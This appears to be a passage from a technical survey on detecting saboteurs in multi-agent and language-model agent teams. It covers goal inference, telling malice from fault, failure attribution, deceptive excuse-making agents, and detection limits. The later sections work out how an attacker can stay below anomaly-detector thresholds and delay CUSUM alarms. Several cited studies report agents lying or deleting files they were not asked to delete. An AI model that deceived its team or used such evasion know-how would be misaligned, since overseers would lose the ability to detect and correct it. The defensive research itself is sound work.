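The solver is clearly better than the language model, but the language model's score of 0.13 in Avalon is suspiciously low. A player that knows only its own role gets one of six players right, for a score of at least 0.17. Either the model, GPT-4o-mini, lost track of its own role or the prompt never stated it, so 0.13 probably isn't a fair measure of how well it reasons about others. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, scored between 0.15 and 0.17. All five date from 2025 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model like DeepSeek-R1, which nearly matched GRAIL.

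The solver's score has problems too. Its accuracy rose sharply in Avalon's last round, when one evil player tries to name the good player called Merlin. If the attempt succeeds, the solver learns both players' roles, so part of its average accuracy seems to come from information that arrives too late to protect the team. In Mafia, the solver was only slightly better than chance. Exact roles are also harder to identify than sides, and confusing two good roles would not lead a team to accuse anyone.

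### Saboteurs that know how the team reasons

GRAIL's network learned how past saboteurs behaved, and Xu and colleagues' solver assumes that claims are usually true. A saboteur that knows this can behave differently. Game theory addresses this problem with equilibria, sets of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own.

A small invented game shows what this adds. A teammate has a one-in-three chance of being a saboteur, as in six-player Avalon. The team first gives it a small task. A saboteur that ruins this task gains 1 point, but the team identifies it and gives it no more work. If the teammate does the task properly, the team decides whether to trust it with a large task. A saboteur would ruin the large task, gaining 4 points while the team loses 4. If the team does the large task without the teammate, the team loses 1 point.

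The team is indifferent about trusting the teammate when the expected loss from sabotage equals the cost of doing without it. This happens when the probability that the teammate is a saboteur is 1/4. If a saboteur does the small task properly with probability $x$, the probability after a good first task is

$$\frac{x/3}{x/3 + 2/3} = \frac{x}{x+2}$$

This equals 1/4 when $x = 2/3$. The saboteur is indifferent when 4 times its chance of getting the large task equals the 1 it could gain immediately. In equilibrium, the team trusts the teammate with the large task one time in four, and the saboteur does the small task properly two times in three. A good first task lowers the team's suspicion only from 33% to 25%.

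Suppose the team learned from past games in which saboteurs did the small task properly only 20% of the time. After a good first task, it would calculate a probability of 0.2/2.2, or 9%, that the teammate is a saboteur, and would always trust it. A saboteur that knew this would always do the small task properly and gain 4. Against the equilibrium strategy, a saboteur gains only 1 on average, whatever it does.

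This protection has a serious drawback, because the team does without a sound teammate on three in four large tasks. A team that meets mostly clumsy saboteurs would do better with the learned estimate. Real games are also much harder to solve, since several saboteurs can coordinate and talk over many rounds. An agent can prepare for opponents that adapt by training against copies of itself. Rahimirad and colleagues mention an earlier agent, DeepRole, that learned five-player Avalon this way but didn't take part in the discussion.

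### Where goal inference goes wrong

Pereira's definition of goal recognition, which follows that of Ramírez and Geffner, requires the true goal to be on the observer's list. If it isn't, Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the wrong goals. Suppose 10% of the warehouse robots are going to a charging station, and the likelihood of using the corridor is 0.88 for that goal, the same as for the fuel store. After three trips through the corridor, an observer without charging on its list gives the hostile goal a probability of 80%. With charging on the list, the probability is 9%. An observer can check whether all its goals explain the actions poorly, but that check would not reveal the missing goal here, because the fuel store explains the actions well.

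The second assumption is that the teammate acts almost rationally. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) explains that cost-based methods treat actions that fit a nearly optimal plan as evidence that the agent intends the plan's goal. A robot that navigates badly may therefore seem to have a hostile goal when it is only lost. This effect depends on $\beta$. After one trip through the corridor, the probability of the hostile goal is 1.6% if $\beta$ is 0.25, 7% if it is 1 and 80% if it is 3. A team would need to estimate $\beta$ from its members' normal behavior. The tests by Ramírez and Geffner don't show how hard this is, because they used equal priors, and $\beta$ then has no effect on which goal is most likely.

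The observer also needs a correct description of the world. If it believes that a blocked passage is open, a healthy robot's detour around it looks deliberate. Pereira studies descriptions in which some requirements or effects of actions are uncertain. Five such uncertainties give 2⁵ = 32 possible versions of the world, and the same actions may suggest different goals in each.

The prior matters most when there is little evidence, and hidden-role games make this stage look easier than it is in practice. In six-player Avalon, a player on the good side knows that two of the other five are evil, so its suspicion of each starts at 40%. Evidence as strong as one trip through the corridor would raise that to 83%. With a prior of 1%, the same evidence would raise it to only 7%. GRAIL also has the exact number of saboteurs, while a real team usually doesn't know whether there are any.

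The calculation for the warehouse robot assumes that the robot's goal never changes, which is false if an attacker takes it over. If the robot avoided the corridor on three earlier trips, the probability of the hostile goal has fallen from 1% to about 0.0025%. After the takeover, three trips through the corridor bring it back to 1%, and three more bring it to 80%. An observer can shorten this delay by giving old trips less weight, as with trust scores, or by assigning a small probability to a change of goal before each trip.

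## Telling malice from fault, incompetence and unfamiliar conventions

Goal inference can make a robot that is only lost look hostile, so an observer also has to consider innocent explanations for odd behavior. Suppose a warehouse robot keeps leaving pallets in front of the loading dock, where they block the door. There are four possible causes:

- **Fault:** its position sensor is off by two meters.
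- **Incompetence:** it never learned to handle heavy pallets, so it sets them down too early.
- **Unfamiliar convention:** it learned its job in a warehouse where another robot collects the pallets at the door.
- **Malice:** an attacker wants the dock blocked.

The blocked door looks the same in all four cases. The table shows what each cause usually predicts about further evidence.

| Cause | Where failures cluster | Effect of correction | Direction of errors | Concealment |
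|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Wherever the broken part is in use | None until someone repairs it | Often consistent | None, but the agent may not know it is broken |
| Incompetence | Hard steps | Some improvement | Mostly scattered | Rare |
| Unfamiliar convention | Steps that need coordination | Improvement once either side learns the other's convention | Consistent | None |
| Malice | Steps where failure does the most harm | Little or none | Consistent | Likely |

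No single column is enough to identify malice, because another cause can produce almost the same entry.

### Failures that cluster where they hurt most

Suppose a faulty agent fails 20% of its steps, whatever they are. A saboteur fails 80% of critical steps, where a failure costs the team the most, and only 5% of routine steps. An observer sees an agent fail four of five critical steps and one of twenty routine steps. The critical steps favor sabotage by

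$$\frac{0.8^4 \times 0.2}{0.2^4 \times 0.8} = 64$$

and the routine steps by

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.95^{19}}{0.2 \times 0.8^{19}} \approx 6.5$$

The combined evidence is about 420 times as likely to come from a saboteur as from a faulty agent. But if there is only one saboteur for every 1,000 faulty agents, the odds of sabotage are 420 to 1,000, a probability of about 30%.

Even 30% is too high, because the calculation leaves out incompetent agents. Critical steps are often the hard ones, such as landing a drone or changing a live database. An agent that fails 80% of hard steps and 5% of easy ones would then produce the same record as the saboteur. If there are ten such agents for every saboteur, the probability of sabotage falls to about 7%, and incompetence becomes the most likely explanation at 75%. More observations of the same kind would not change the ratio between these two probabilities,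 because both causes make those observations equally likely.

The observer needs steps that are critical but easy, or hard but unimportant. The table gives the failure rates in this example.

| Cause | Easy, routine | Hard, routine | Easy, critical | Hard, critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Incompetence | 5% | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| Malice | 5% | 5% | 80% | 80% |

Each failure on an easy critical step favors malice over incompetence by 16 to 1, and each success on a hard routine step does so by almost 5 to 1. A team that rarely has such steps could create some, for example by asking the robot to move a light pallet out of an emergency exit. The rates are invented, and real faults can be harder to tell from incompetence. A gripper that slips only under heavy loads also fails mostly on hard steps, so the observer might retrain a robot that needs a new gripper.

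### Correcting the agent and repeating the task

A team can separate incompetence from malice by showing an agent how to do the step it fails at and seeing whether it improves. Suppose this cuts an incompetent agent's failure rate from 80% to 30%, while a saboteur's stays at 80%. If a suspect agent fails four of its next five attempts after being shown the step, the evidence favors sabotage over incompetence by about 14 to 1. A broken agent wouldn't improve either, so the team should check the agent's hardware and inputs before concluding that it is malicious.

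An observer can also repeat the same task without any correction and see whether the errors point in one direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this for language models by splitting the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average behavior and the right answer, and variance is the scatter around that average. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance. The next table applies the squared-error version to two robots that each place three pallets.

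| Robot | Distance from the target (meters) | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 4 | 9 | 0.67 | 7% |
| B | −3, 0, 3 | 0 | 6 | 100% |

Robot B's errors are scattered and serve no aim, so sabotage is unlikely. Robot A's consistent errors could come from a saboteur that wants the pallets three meters to the right or from a tilted camera. Scattered errors are therefore fairly good evidence against a single hostile aim, but consistent errors have several possible causes, including malice. If a saboteur strikes only at critical steps, its errors also look scattered when the observer pools those steps with routine ones, so the observer should measure critical and routine steps separately.

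Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. The models' errors became more scattered the longer they reasoned and the more actions they took. Even among repeated answers to the same question, longer reasoning came with more scatter but similar accuracy. Larger models' errors were less scattered on easy questions and about as scattered or more so on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. If current models behave the same way, honest failures on long tasks should mostly be scattered, so a string of failures that all favor one outcome is more suspicious on a long task than on a short one.

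The method needs many repetitions under the same conditions and a known right answer to measure bias against. An operator can easily rerun a language model 30 times but can't recreate the same conditions for a robot team.

### Testing whether the agent intended the damage

A robot may block the dock on purpose or as a side effect of something else. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention in a way that separates the two. An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He wouldn't have started the fire if he had been guaranteed the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still have started it if the car had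 been certain to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

Formally, let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $\hat\pi$ an alternative policy and $U$ the agent's utility. The agent intended the outcomes $Y$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U \text{ with } Y \text{ fixed as it would be under } \pi]$$

and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies this. The condition on smaller sets keeps side effects out. Suppose a hostile robot gains 10 from a blocked dock and 2 from doing its normal work, which it can't do while it blocks the door. If the dock were blocked anyway, working would bring it 12, which is at least as good as 10, so it intended to block the dock. Another robot parks in the doorway because the radio signal is better there, which is worth 3 to it. With the dock blocked anyway, working still brings it only 2, so the blockage was a side effect.

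An observer usually doesn't know a teammate's utility. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioral test, in which the observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent's behavior changes. In the warehouse, the team could close the road outside the dock, so that nothing could leave whatever the robot did. If the robot then goes back to work or blocks a second exit, the blockage was probably its aim. If it stays in the doorway, it probably had another reason to be there.

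Ward and colleagues apply the test to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the goal is to collect a coin at the end of each level. When other researchers placed the coin directly in front of one agent, it ignored the coin and kept running to the end. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behavior, although it had collected the coin on every normal level it finished. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course when the coin moved, so it did intend to get the coin. Likewise, a teammate can look cooperative for a long time while following a different aim that happens to produce the same results.

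The test agrees with the formal definition only if the agent always acts optimally for its goal and changes its behavior only when it gains by doing so. A broken or incompetent agent doesn't meet this condition, since it may stay in the doorway because it failed to notice the closed road. The test can also give a wrong answer when the intervention changes something besides what it was meant to change. For example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the added sentence made the request look more dangerous.

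Intention also depends on what the agent believes. When Lin and colleagues falsified a Stalker's observations, it did as much damage as one the attacker controlled directly, but it was still following the policy that had served the team in training. On this definition, only the attacker intended the harm. The team still has to respond, but correcting the Stalker's observations might be enough.

### Competence with some partner

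An unconventional teammate can fail all the tests so far because its errors are consistent, often occur at important joint steps, and may persist despite instructions if neither side knows which convention the other expects. Another test, from research on ad hoc teamwork, is whether anyone could work well with this teammate.

Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, train an agent to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Their method alternates between improving the agent and generating new partners that it handles badly. If the method rewarded partners only for causing trouble, it would produce partners that nobody could work with, so they also require competence. A teammate $\pi$ is competent from a state $s$ if

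$$V(s \mid \pi, \text{BR}(\pi)) \ge K$$

Here $V$ is the team's expected return from that state onwards, $\text{BR}(\pi)$ is the best response, meaning the partner that achieves the highest return with $\pi$, and $K$ is a threshold. Cooperative regret is the difference between the best partner's return and the actual partner's. High regret with a competent teammate suggests an unfamiliar convention, because there is a better partner that the current one could learn from.

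Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two agents each choose H, T or S every round. The team earns 1 point if both choose H or both choose T, and nothing if one chooses H and the other T. If either agent chooses S, the team loses 1 point and the game ends. Otherwise the game lasts five rounds. The table shows three possible teammates of an observer that always plays H.

| Teammate | Return with the observer | Return with the best partner from the start | Return if the best partner takes over after round 1 |
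|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays T | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Always plays S | −1 | −1 | Game already over |
| Plays T until its partner plays H, then S | −1 | 5 | −1 |

The first teammate follows a convention the observer doesn't know, and the second can't work with anyone. The third looks competent if the observer tests it only from the start of the game, but once the observer has played H, no partner can rescue the team. Wang and colleagues therefore require a teammate to be competent from the states it actually reaches with its current partner. When they trained partners to maximize regret from the start of the game, the partner chose S almost with certainty in over a third of the game's 341 unfinished states. With their own objective, the probability of choosing S was close to zero in every state. Their general guarantee is weaker, since it bounds competence only on average over the visited states.

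An observer would need the following to run the test on a suspect teammate:

1. It needs a way to start from the states in which things went wrong. If a simulator can return to a saved state, this is simple. Otherwise, the observer can play with the teammate up to some step and then let another partner take over, counting only what happens afterwards.
2. It needs a good partner for the teammate. Wang and colleagues train one by reinforcement learning, which can take as much effort as training any other agent.
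3. It needs to know the team's reward and choose a threshold for "doing well".

The teammate must also behave the same way throughout the test. Wang and colleagues assume that it acts only on the current state. A teammate that remembers earlier steps is harder to test, because a partner that takes over midway has not seen those steps.

If the trained partner does well, this proves that the teammate can cooperate, but if it does badly, the teammate may be incompetent or the training may have failed to find a good partner. An observer should raise its estimate of the best possible return with a teammate whenever another partner beats the trained one, as Wang and colleagues did in their tests.

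Failing the test doesn't prove malice either. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that cooks well but makes a safety stop for the rest of the episode if its partner comes too close. After that, no partner can finish a dish, so the robot is incompetent from that state. This behavior could come from a designer who cared about safety or from training that rewarded the robot for hurting its partner. The paper therefore defines sabotage as a property of the objective behind a policy, not of the policy itself. An observer that sees only behavior can't tell the two cases apart, but one with access to the training objective might.

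A saboteur could also pass the test by deliberately using a convention its teammates don't know. The team would then need to learn the convention, as it would with an honest stranger. If the saboteur unpredictably switched conventions each time its teammates learned one, no partner could do well with it, and it would fail the test.

### Naming the agent behind a failed run

In teams of language-model agents, diagnosis usually begins with the record of a failed run. Which agent is responsible depends on how responsibility is defined. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the run. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. Suppose an analyst enters a wrong figure at step 3, a reviewer overlooks it at step 5 and a manager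 sends the report to the client at step 7. Correcting step 3 would have saved the report, so the analyst is responsible under the first definition. Someone could still have caught the error until the report went out, so the manager is responsible under the second.

Checking either definition properly requires rerunning the task with changes. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) instead has a language model read the log, all at once or one step at a time, and estimate which correction would have reversed the failure.

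In *AEGIS*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a set of 9,533 failures with known causes. They took successful runs from six kinds of language-model team, had another model introduce errors by altering what an agent read or replacing what it wrote, and kept the runs in which the team then failed. Each run is labeled with the agents responsible and their types of error, from a list of 14 based on over 150 natural failures. Examples are withholding information from a teammate and skipping a check.

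They also tested models on Who&When, a set of 184 failures that people labeled. The table gives F1 scores in percent. Naming the pair means correctly identifying both the agent and its type of error.

| Model | Injected errors: agent | Injected errors: type | Injected errors: pair | Who&When: agent | Who&When: type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 4.5 | 11.2 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 35.8 | 20.2 | 5.5 | 49.9 | 1.6 |
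| Qwen2.5 (14B), trained on injected errors | 76.5 | 27.5 | 16.6 | 51.1 | 9.9 |
| o3 | 40.3 | 22.4 | 7.9 | 53.1 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.0 | 23.5 | 7.0 | 55.6 | 11.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that it is easier to identify which agent failed than why. The gap is large for every model in the table, although the error-type scores on Who&When are less reliable because Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned the labels from written explanations. Training on injected errors more than doubled the score for naming the agent on similar runs but barely changed it on failures that people had labeled. The trained model probably learned partly to recognize traces of the injection, and Kong and colleagues saw overfitting to the style of their synthetic data after more than two training passes. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

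These labels also don't identify malice. Every error in the set came from deliberate interference, but Kong and colleagues designed the errors to resemble natural ones. A saboteur could commit any of the 14 types on purpose, so an observer with a perfect classifier of error types still wouldn't know which of the four causes led to a skipped check.

### Plausible excuses

An agent can do harm without making any identifiable error. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, had a professor's agent arrange a meeting with the agents of several teaching assistants. They then replaced one assistant's agent with one that answered promptly but kept making excuses for why its assistant couldn't attend. With three assistants, the team booked the meeting in at most 40% of runs, compared with 70% to 100% in the same settings when every agent was honest. The drop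 is large, though there were few runs. Some professors' agents booked a time and canceled it after the objection, and others waited for the professor to decide.

Each excuse was one a busy person might give, and an observer without access to the assistant's calendar couldn't refute it. Chugh and colleagues conclude that it is often impossible to tell strategic deception from honest communication, for example when nobody can check a claim until later.

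The outcome does not help distinguish malice from incompetence, because honest teams failed in the same way. When the professor's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and kept a separate conversation with each assistant, honest teams with three or more assistants never succeeded. They exchanged messages without agreeing on a time, or booked different times for different people. In another setting, two honest agents exchanged an average of 162 messages to arrange a meeting that needed only a few. A monitor that treated long delays as a sign of sabotage would have flagged many of these agents.

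The same study shows how an honest agent can pass on a lie. The models refused direct requests to deceive, but they repeated false information that their user presented as fact. When one agent told another that an existing appointment had been canceled, the other often deleted it without checking. The speaker isn't malicious in Ward and colleagues' sense, because it has no reason to think the claim is false. Questioning the speaker may reveal nothing, so the observer has to trace the claim back to the person who supplied it.

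*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) similarly separates harm by a careless operator from harm by a malicious one. In one example, a company tells an agent to stop customers from canceling, and the agent finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. A malicious operator might have ordered the same messages, so telling the two cases apart would require the agent's instructions and its record of decisions.

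### Checking claims against the logs

Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organizations. The agents ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and each had private files and tools that its teammates could learn about only through messages. In one of the 20 kinds of failure they found, an agent said that a document had not been provided, although a teammate it had never contacted had it. An outsider could not tell this from a deliberate lie. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that separating honest errors from strategic deception requires logs of what happened on each agent's machine.

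The table lists several patterns such a log could reveal behind a false claim that something was missing or unavailable. The first three come from runs in their study.

| What the log shows | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| The agent never asked the teammate that had the document | Carelessness |
| The agent asked but finished before the answer arrived | Poor timing |
| One tool was disabled, and the agent overlooked another that would have worked | Ignorance of its own abilities |
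| The agent opened the document and then denied having it | Deception, or loss of the document from its working memory |

Teammates are unlikely to collect this evidence themselves. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. Automated tagging also makes mistakes when the logs have gaps, because an unlogged action looks like one the agent invented. People checked the most important cases, but much of the tagging was automated, so the study is better evidence of which failures occur than of how often they occur.

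Even a complete log records actions, not reasons. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of suspected deception by deployed AI systems, gives the example of a coding agent that deletes files it was not asked to delete. The agent may be pursuing its own objective, or it may have misunderstood or forgotten its instructions. The study's classifier defaults to ordinary error when uncertain, which amounts to a low prior probability of malice. The study predicts that this assumption will become less plausible for some behavior as models get better at following instructions.

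That argument is sound when an agent fails at something it almost always does well. It is weaker on long, hard tasks. Hägele and colleagues found that the same model could succeed at such a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so an earlier success doesn't show that a later failure was deliberate.

The observer also has to know whom the agent serves. In runs by Shekkizhar and colleagues, withholding information was correct for an agent negotiating a price but a failure for one covering up a security incident. In one cover-up, an agent received proof of which machine the attacker had used but reported a different one, because it had private instructions to do so. The log shows that it had the proof, but an observer would also need to see the instructions to know that the agent was ordered to give the false report and hadn't made a mistake.

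## Attackers who imitate normal behavior

An attacker that knows how observers judge a teammate can choose actions that look ordinary to them, as the subtle attacks on language-model teams did with words. In some control networks, it can choose inputs that observers cannot detect at all. In most teams, though, a teammate that behaves exactly as it always has is still doing its job, so the attacker must deviate somewhere to cause harm. A detector can therefore limit the damage even if it never raises an alarm, because the attacker has to limit its deviations to avoid detection.

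How much harm an attacker can do undetected depends on what the observers don't know. Suppose a drone can pass a building on the left or the right, and its neighbors assign each a probability of 0.5. Only the drone can see that the left side is blocked. If an attacker sends it left, every neighbor scores the move as perfectly normal.

### The worst attack that looks normal on average

Kazari and colleagues tried to calculate this limit for their 2023 detector. They assume that the attacker controls one teammate $v$, knows every observer's threshold and can see the probabilities that every observer's predictor gives for $v$'s actions. An attacker with less information can't do better, because this one could always ignore the extra information.

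They call an attack expectedly undetectable if the expected normality score stays at or above the threshold for every observer $i$ at every step $t$:

$$\mathbb{E}[c^{iv}_t] \ge \beta^{iv}$$

Here $c^{iv}_t$ is the average score over the last $w$ steps and $\beta^{iv}$ is observer $i$'s threshold. The worst-case attack lowers the team's expected discounted reward the most while meeting this condition.

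Finding that attack is impractical, because the condition at each step depends on a window of earlier scores. Kazari and colleagues replace it with a single condition per observer, which covers the whole run:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1} z^{i}_t\right] \ge \beta^{iv}$$

Here $z^i_t$ is the score for one step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The left side is a weighted average of all the scores, with more weight on earlier steps. The scores now add up the way rewards do, so reinforcement learning can handle them.

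Every expectedly undetectable attack also meets the new condition, for two reasons:

1. The average score over the first $T$ steps is a weighted average of windowed scores. With a window of 5 and $T = 12$, it combines the windowed scores at steps 2, 7 and 12 with weights of 2/12, 5/12 and 5/12. If each has an expected value of at least $\beta^{iv}$, so does the combination.
2. The discounted average is in turn a weighted average of these running averages. The weight for $T$ is $(1-\gamma)^2\gamma^{T-1}T$, and the weights add up to 1.

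An attack can meet the relaxed condition without meeting the original one. Suppose the threshold is −1, and over a 20-step episode an attacker scores 0 for ten steps and then −1.8 for ten. Its overall average is −0.9, which meets the relaxed condition, but its 5-step average falls to −1.8, which violates the original. The relaxed problem therefore allows every attack that the original allows and some others too, so its maximum harm is at least as high. A defender who knew that maximum would have an upper bound on the harm from any expectedly undetectable attack.

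### An estimate, not a certificate

The guarantee covers only attacks that meet the condition on average, and an attack can do that and still be detected. An attacker with an expected windowed score of −0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.2 meets a threshold of −1, but has a 40% chance of scoring below it at any given step. An attack can also escape detection without meeting the condition. Suppose an attack can do its harm with a score of −0.5 in 80% of episodes but scores −4 in the rest. Its expected score is −1.2, so the bound doesn't apply, although the attack escapes in four episodes out of five. The bound also doesn't cover an attacker that doesn't mind an alarm because it has done its damage by then.

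The second problem is that reinforcement learning finds a good attack but not necessarily the best one. Suppose the worst expectedly undetectable attack reduces the team's reward by 60 points and the relaxed maximum is 70, but training finds an attack that reduces it by 50. A defender who treated 50 as the limit would underestimate the possible harm. Kazari and colleagues rely on a 2019 proof by Paternain and colleagues that this kind of procedure converges to the optimum for given thresholds if each round of training finds a good enough policy, but the result doesn't show whether that condition was met. In their experiments, they instead trained attackers with several fixed penalties for low scores. The results show how harm falls as an attacker becomes more cautious, but they don't give the worst case for any particular threshold.

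### How much harm stealth costs the attacker

In the 2023 tests, more cautious attackers were harder to detect because they behaved more like the original teammate, but this usually removed most of their effect. In the ten-unit StarCraft battle, the detector still caught a slightly cautious attacker in under 10 steps on average, with almost no false positives.

The exception was the foraging task, where one trained attack did as much harm as the attack that ignores the detector, but the observers detected it only about 20% of the time. Kazari and colleagues explain this by the two limits of prediction mentioned earlier, either too little correlation between the agents' observations or a task that needs very specific cooperation. The second explanation seems to fit better, since the detector had an AUC of 0.979 against the attack that ignored it, so the observers evidently knew enough to recognize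 an attacker that didn't try to hide. But an attacker could do the same damage while looking normal to them, as with the drone that turns left.

Kazari and colleagues' results don't fully support their 2025 conclusion that only attacks with very limited impact can even partially escape their Gaussian detector. They trained two adaptive attackers per task, penalizing the second more heavily for scores that strayed from the healthy average in either direction. The table gives the team's average reward under each attack, with the detector's AUC in brackets.

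| Task | No attack | Reward-minimizing | Adaptive | Adaptive, more cautious | Random actions | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | −12.7 | −107.6 (0.996) | −96.9 (0.929) | −89.6 (0.954) | −75.6 (0.995) | −42.7 (0.674) |
| Tag | 101.8 | 64.9 (0.993) | 65.1 (0.988) | 69.2 (0.968) | 68.1 (0.843) | 90.4 (0.653) |
| World Comm | 37.6 | 26.7 (0.995) | 27.8 (0.992) | 30.1 (0.912) | 30.4 (0.677) | 34.7 (0.884) |
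| Pistonball | 228.6 | 83.1 (0.999) | 95.5 (0.907) | 139.3 (0.876) | 202.1 (0.997) | 215.1 (0.581) |

The claim holds for the most damaging attack in each task, which the detector caught almost every time. It is doubtful for attacks that did slightly less damage. In Pistonball, the more cautious adaptive attacker cut the reward by 39% and was detected with an AUC of 0.876. In Tag, random actions cut the reward by a third and were detected with an AUC of 0.843. In World Comm, random actions cut the reward by 19%, which Kazari and colleagues call negligible, and were detected with an AUC of 0.677.

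A team that can tolerate few false alarms would probably miss many of these attacks, even with an AUC of 0.876. If the detector's statistic followed bell curves of equal width in normal and attacked episodes, that AUC would mean catching about 24% of attacked episodes at a false-positive rate of 1%, and an AUC of 0.843 would mean catching about 18%. The real curves may differ.

The table also shows that the adaptive attackers were not the worst case. In Tag, random actions did slightly more harm than the more cautious adaptive attacker and were much harder to detect. In World Comm, random actions and that attacker did almost the same harm, but the AUC was 0.677 for random actions and 0.912 for the attacker, which had trained to avoid the detector. In Multiwalker, the larger penalty made the attacker easier to detect. Training clearly missed better attacks, so an informed attacker could do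 better than the adaptive results show.

Still, the Gaussian detector did better than the quantized version of the 2023 method against all eight adaptive attackers. In Pistonball, the quantized detector's AUCs against these attackers were only 0.711 and 0.658.

A team that learns from real attacks has a similar problem, because it sees only what its attackers chose to do. Sun and Wang measure this with a "response gap". Suppose the best policy guarantees the team a reward of 70 under any attack, while the team's current policy earns 65 under the attack it has experienced and would earn 40 under the worst one. The current policy falls 30 points short of the best guarantee, but only 5 of those points appear in the team's experience. The other 25 are the response gap, which an attacker can hide by not using the worst attack.

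### What patience buys

An attacker can also spread its harm over many small deviations, which makes it slower to detect. The minimum detection delay is roughly ln(T)/D, where T is the number of steps between false alarms and D is the divergence, the evidence that each step provides. If T is 10,000 and D is 0.05 nats per step, the minimum delay is 9.21/0.05, or about 184 steps. The ten-unit StarCraft battle lasts at most 150 steps, so the alarm would usually come too late.

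That formula is only a first approximation. It is accurate when false alarms become very rare and the attack stays the same, but an attacker that knows how rare they are can choose a subtler attack to match. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* works out the delay of CUSUM for this case. Here $\gamma$ is the average number of steps between false alarms, not the discount factor, and $D$ is the divergence. For small $D$, the threshold $b$ and the delay satisfy

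$$e^{b} - b - 1 \approx \gamma D, \qquad \text{delay} \approx \frac{e^{-b} + b - 1}{D}$$

At a divergence of 0.05, the delay is about 105 steps, so the alarm would on average come before the battle ends. To delay the average alarm until after the battle, the attacker would have to reduce the divergence to about 0.03. The next table uses 10,000 steps between false alarms and assumes the attack shifts the average of a bell-shaped signal. The last column multiplies the delay by the size of the shift, which measures total harm if harm per step is proportional to the shift.

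| Divergence per step | Shift (standard deviations) | First approximation (steps) | Refined delay (steps) | Total shift before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 92 | 59 | 26 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 184 | 105 | 33 |
| 0.03 | 0.24 | 307 | 158 | 39 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 921 | 367 | 52 |
| 0.0005 | 0.03 | 18,400 | 2,430 | 77 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 92,100 | 4,640 | 66 |

In the last row, the alarm takes almost half the time between false alarms, so it is barely evidence of an attack. The paper calls an attacker covert when the delay grows in proportion to the time between false alarms, which happens once the divergence is around $1/\gamma$ or less.

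The total harm an attacker can do before the alarm has a maximum, here about 77, which grows with the square root of $\gamma$. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer therefore lets a patient attacker do ten times as much harm, although it delays detection of a blatant attack by only a few steps.

Patience helps an attacker only if small deviations cause harm roughly in proportion to their size. If harm grew with the square of the shift, the total would fall from about 12 in the first row to 2.4 in the fifth. A warehouse robot that sets every pallet down a centimeter off may never harm anyone, so a patient attacker has much less to gain against a team that tolerates small errors.

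These delays are also optimistic, because they assume that the observer knows how the attacked teammate will behave. The CUSUM rule of Kazari and colleagues doesn't have this information, and its slack lets any deviation below a certain size go undetected indefinitely. In Pistonball, the AUC against the more cautious adaptive attacker was 0.92 with no slack, 0.87 with a slack of 0.05 and 0.67 with a slack of 0.4.

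An attacker can also pause between bad steps. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) points out that CUSUM is designed for persistent changes, so it takes longer to detect an attack that switches on and off. It still limits how often the attacker can misbehave. In the earlier example with four action dimensions, each step with a score of −5 added 1.62 to the sum and each ordinary step subtracted about 0.5, so if more than 24% of the steps are that bad, the sum keeps rising until it triggers an alarm. Chance fluctuations would push it over the threshold at somewhat lower rates too. This limit doesn't help if the attacker needs only one well-timed step.

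An observer has more time to detect an attacker if it carries the sum over from one episode to the next. The attacker with a divergence of 0.03 would then trigger an alarm early in the second battle on average, provided it controls the same teammate in both.

### Checks and signals the attacker can't foresee

Random inspections remove the advantage of sabotaging rarely. Suppose a team inspects a random 5% of a teammate's finished tasks and always recognizes sabotage when it inspects it. Each sabotaged task then has a one-in-20 chance of exposing the attacker, so on average 19 go undetected before one is caught. Sabotaging one task in a hundred instead of every task delays exposure but doesn't change this average. Good work in between would restore a trust score, but it doesn't make a sabotaged task less likely to be inspected.

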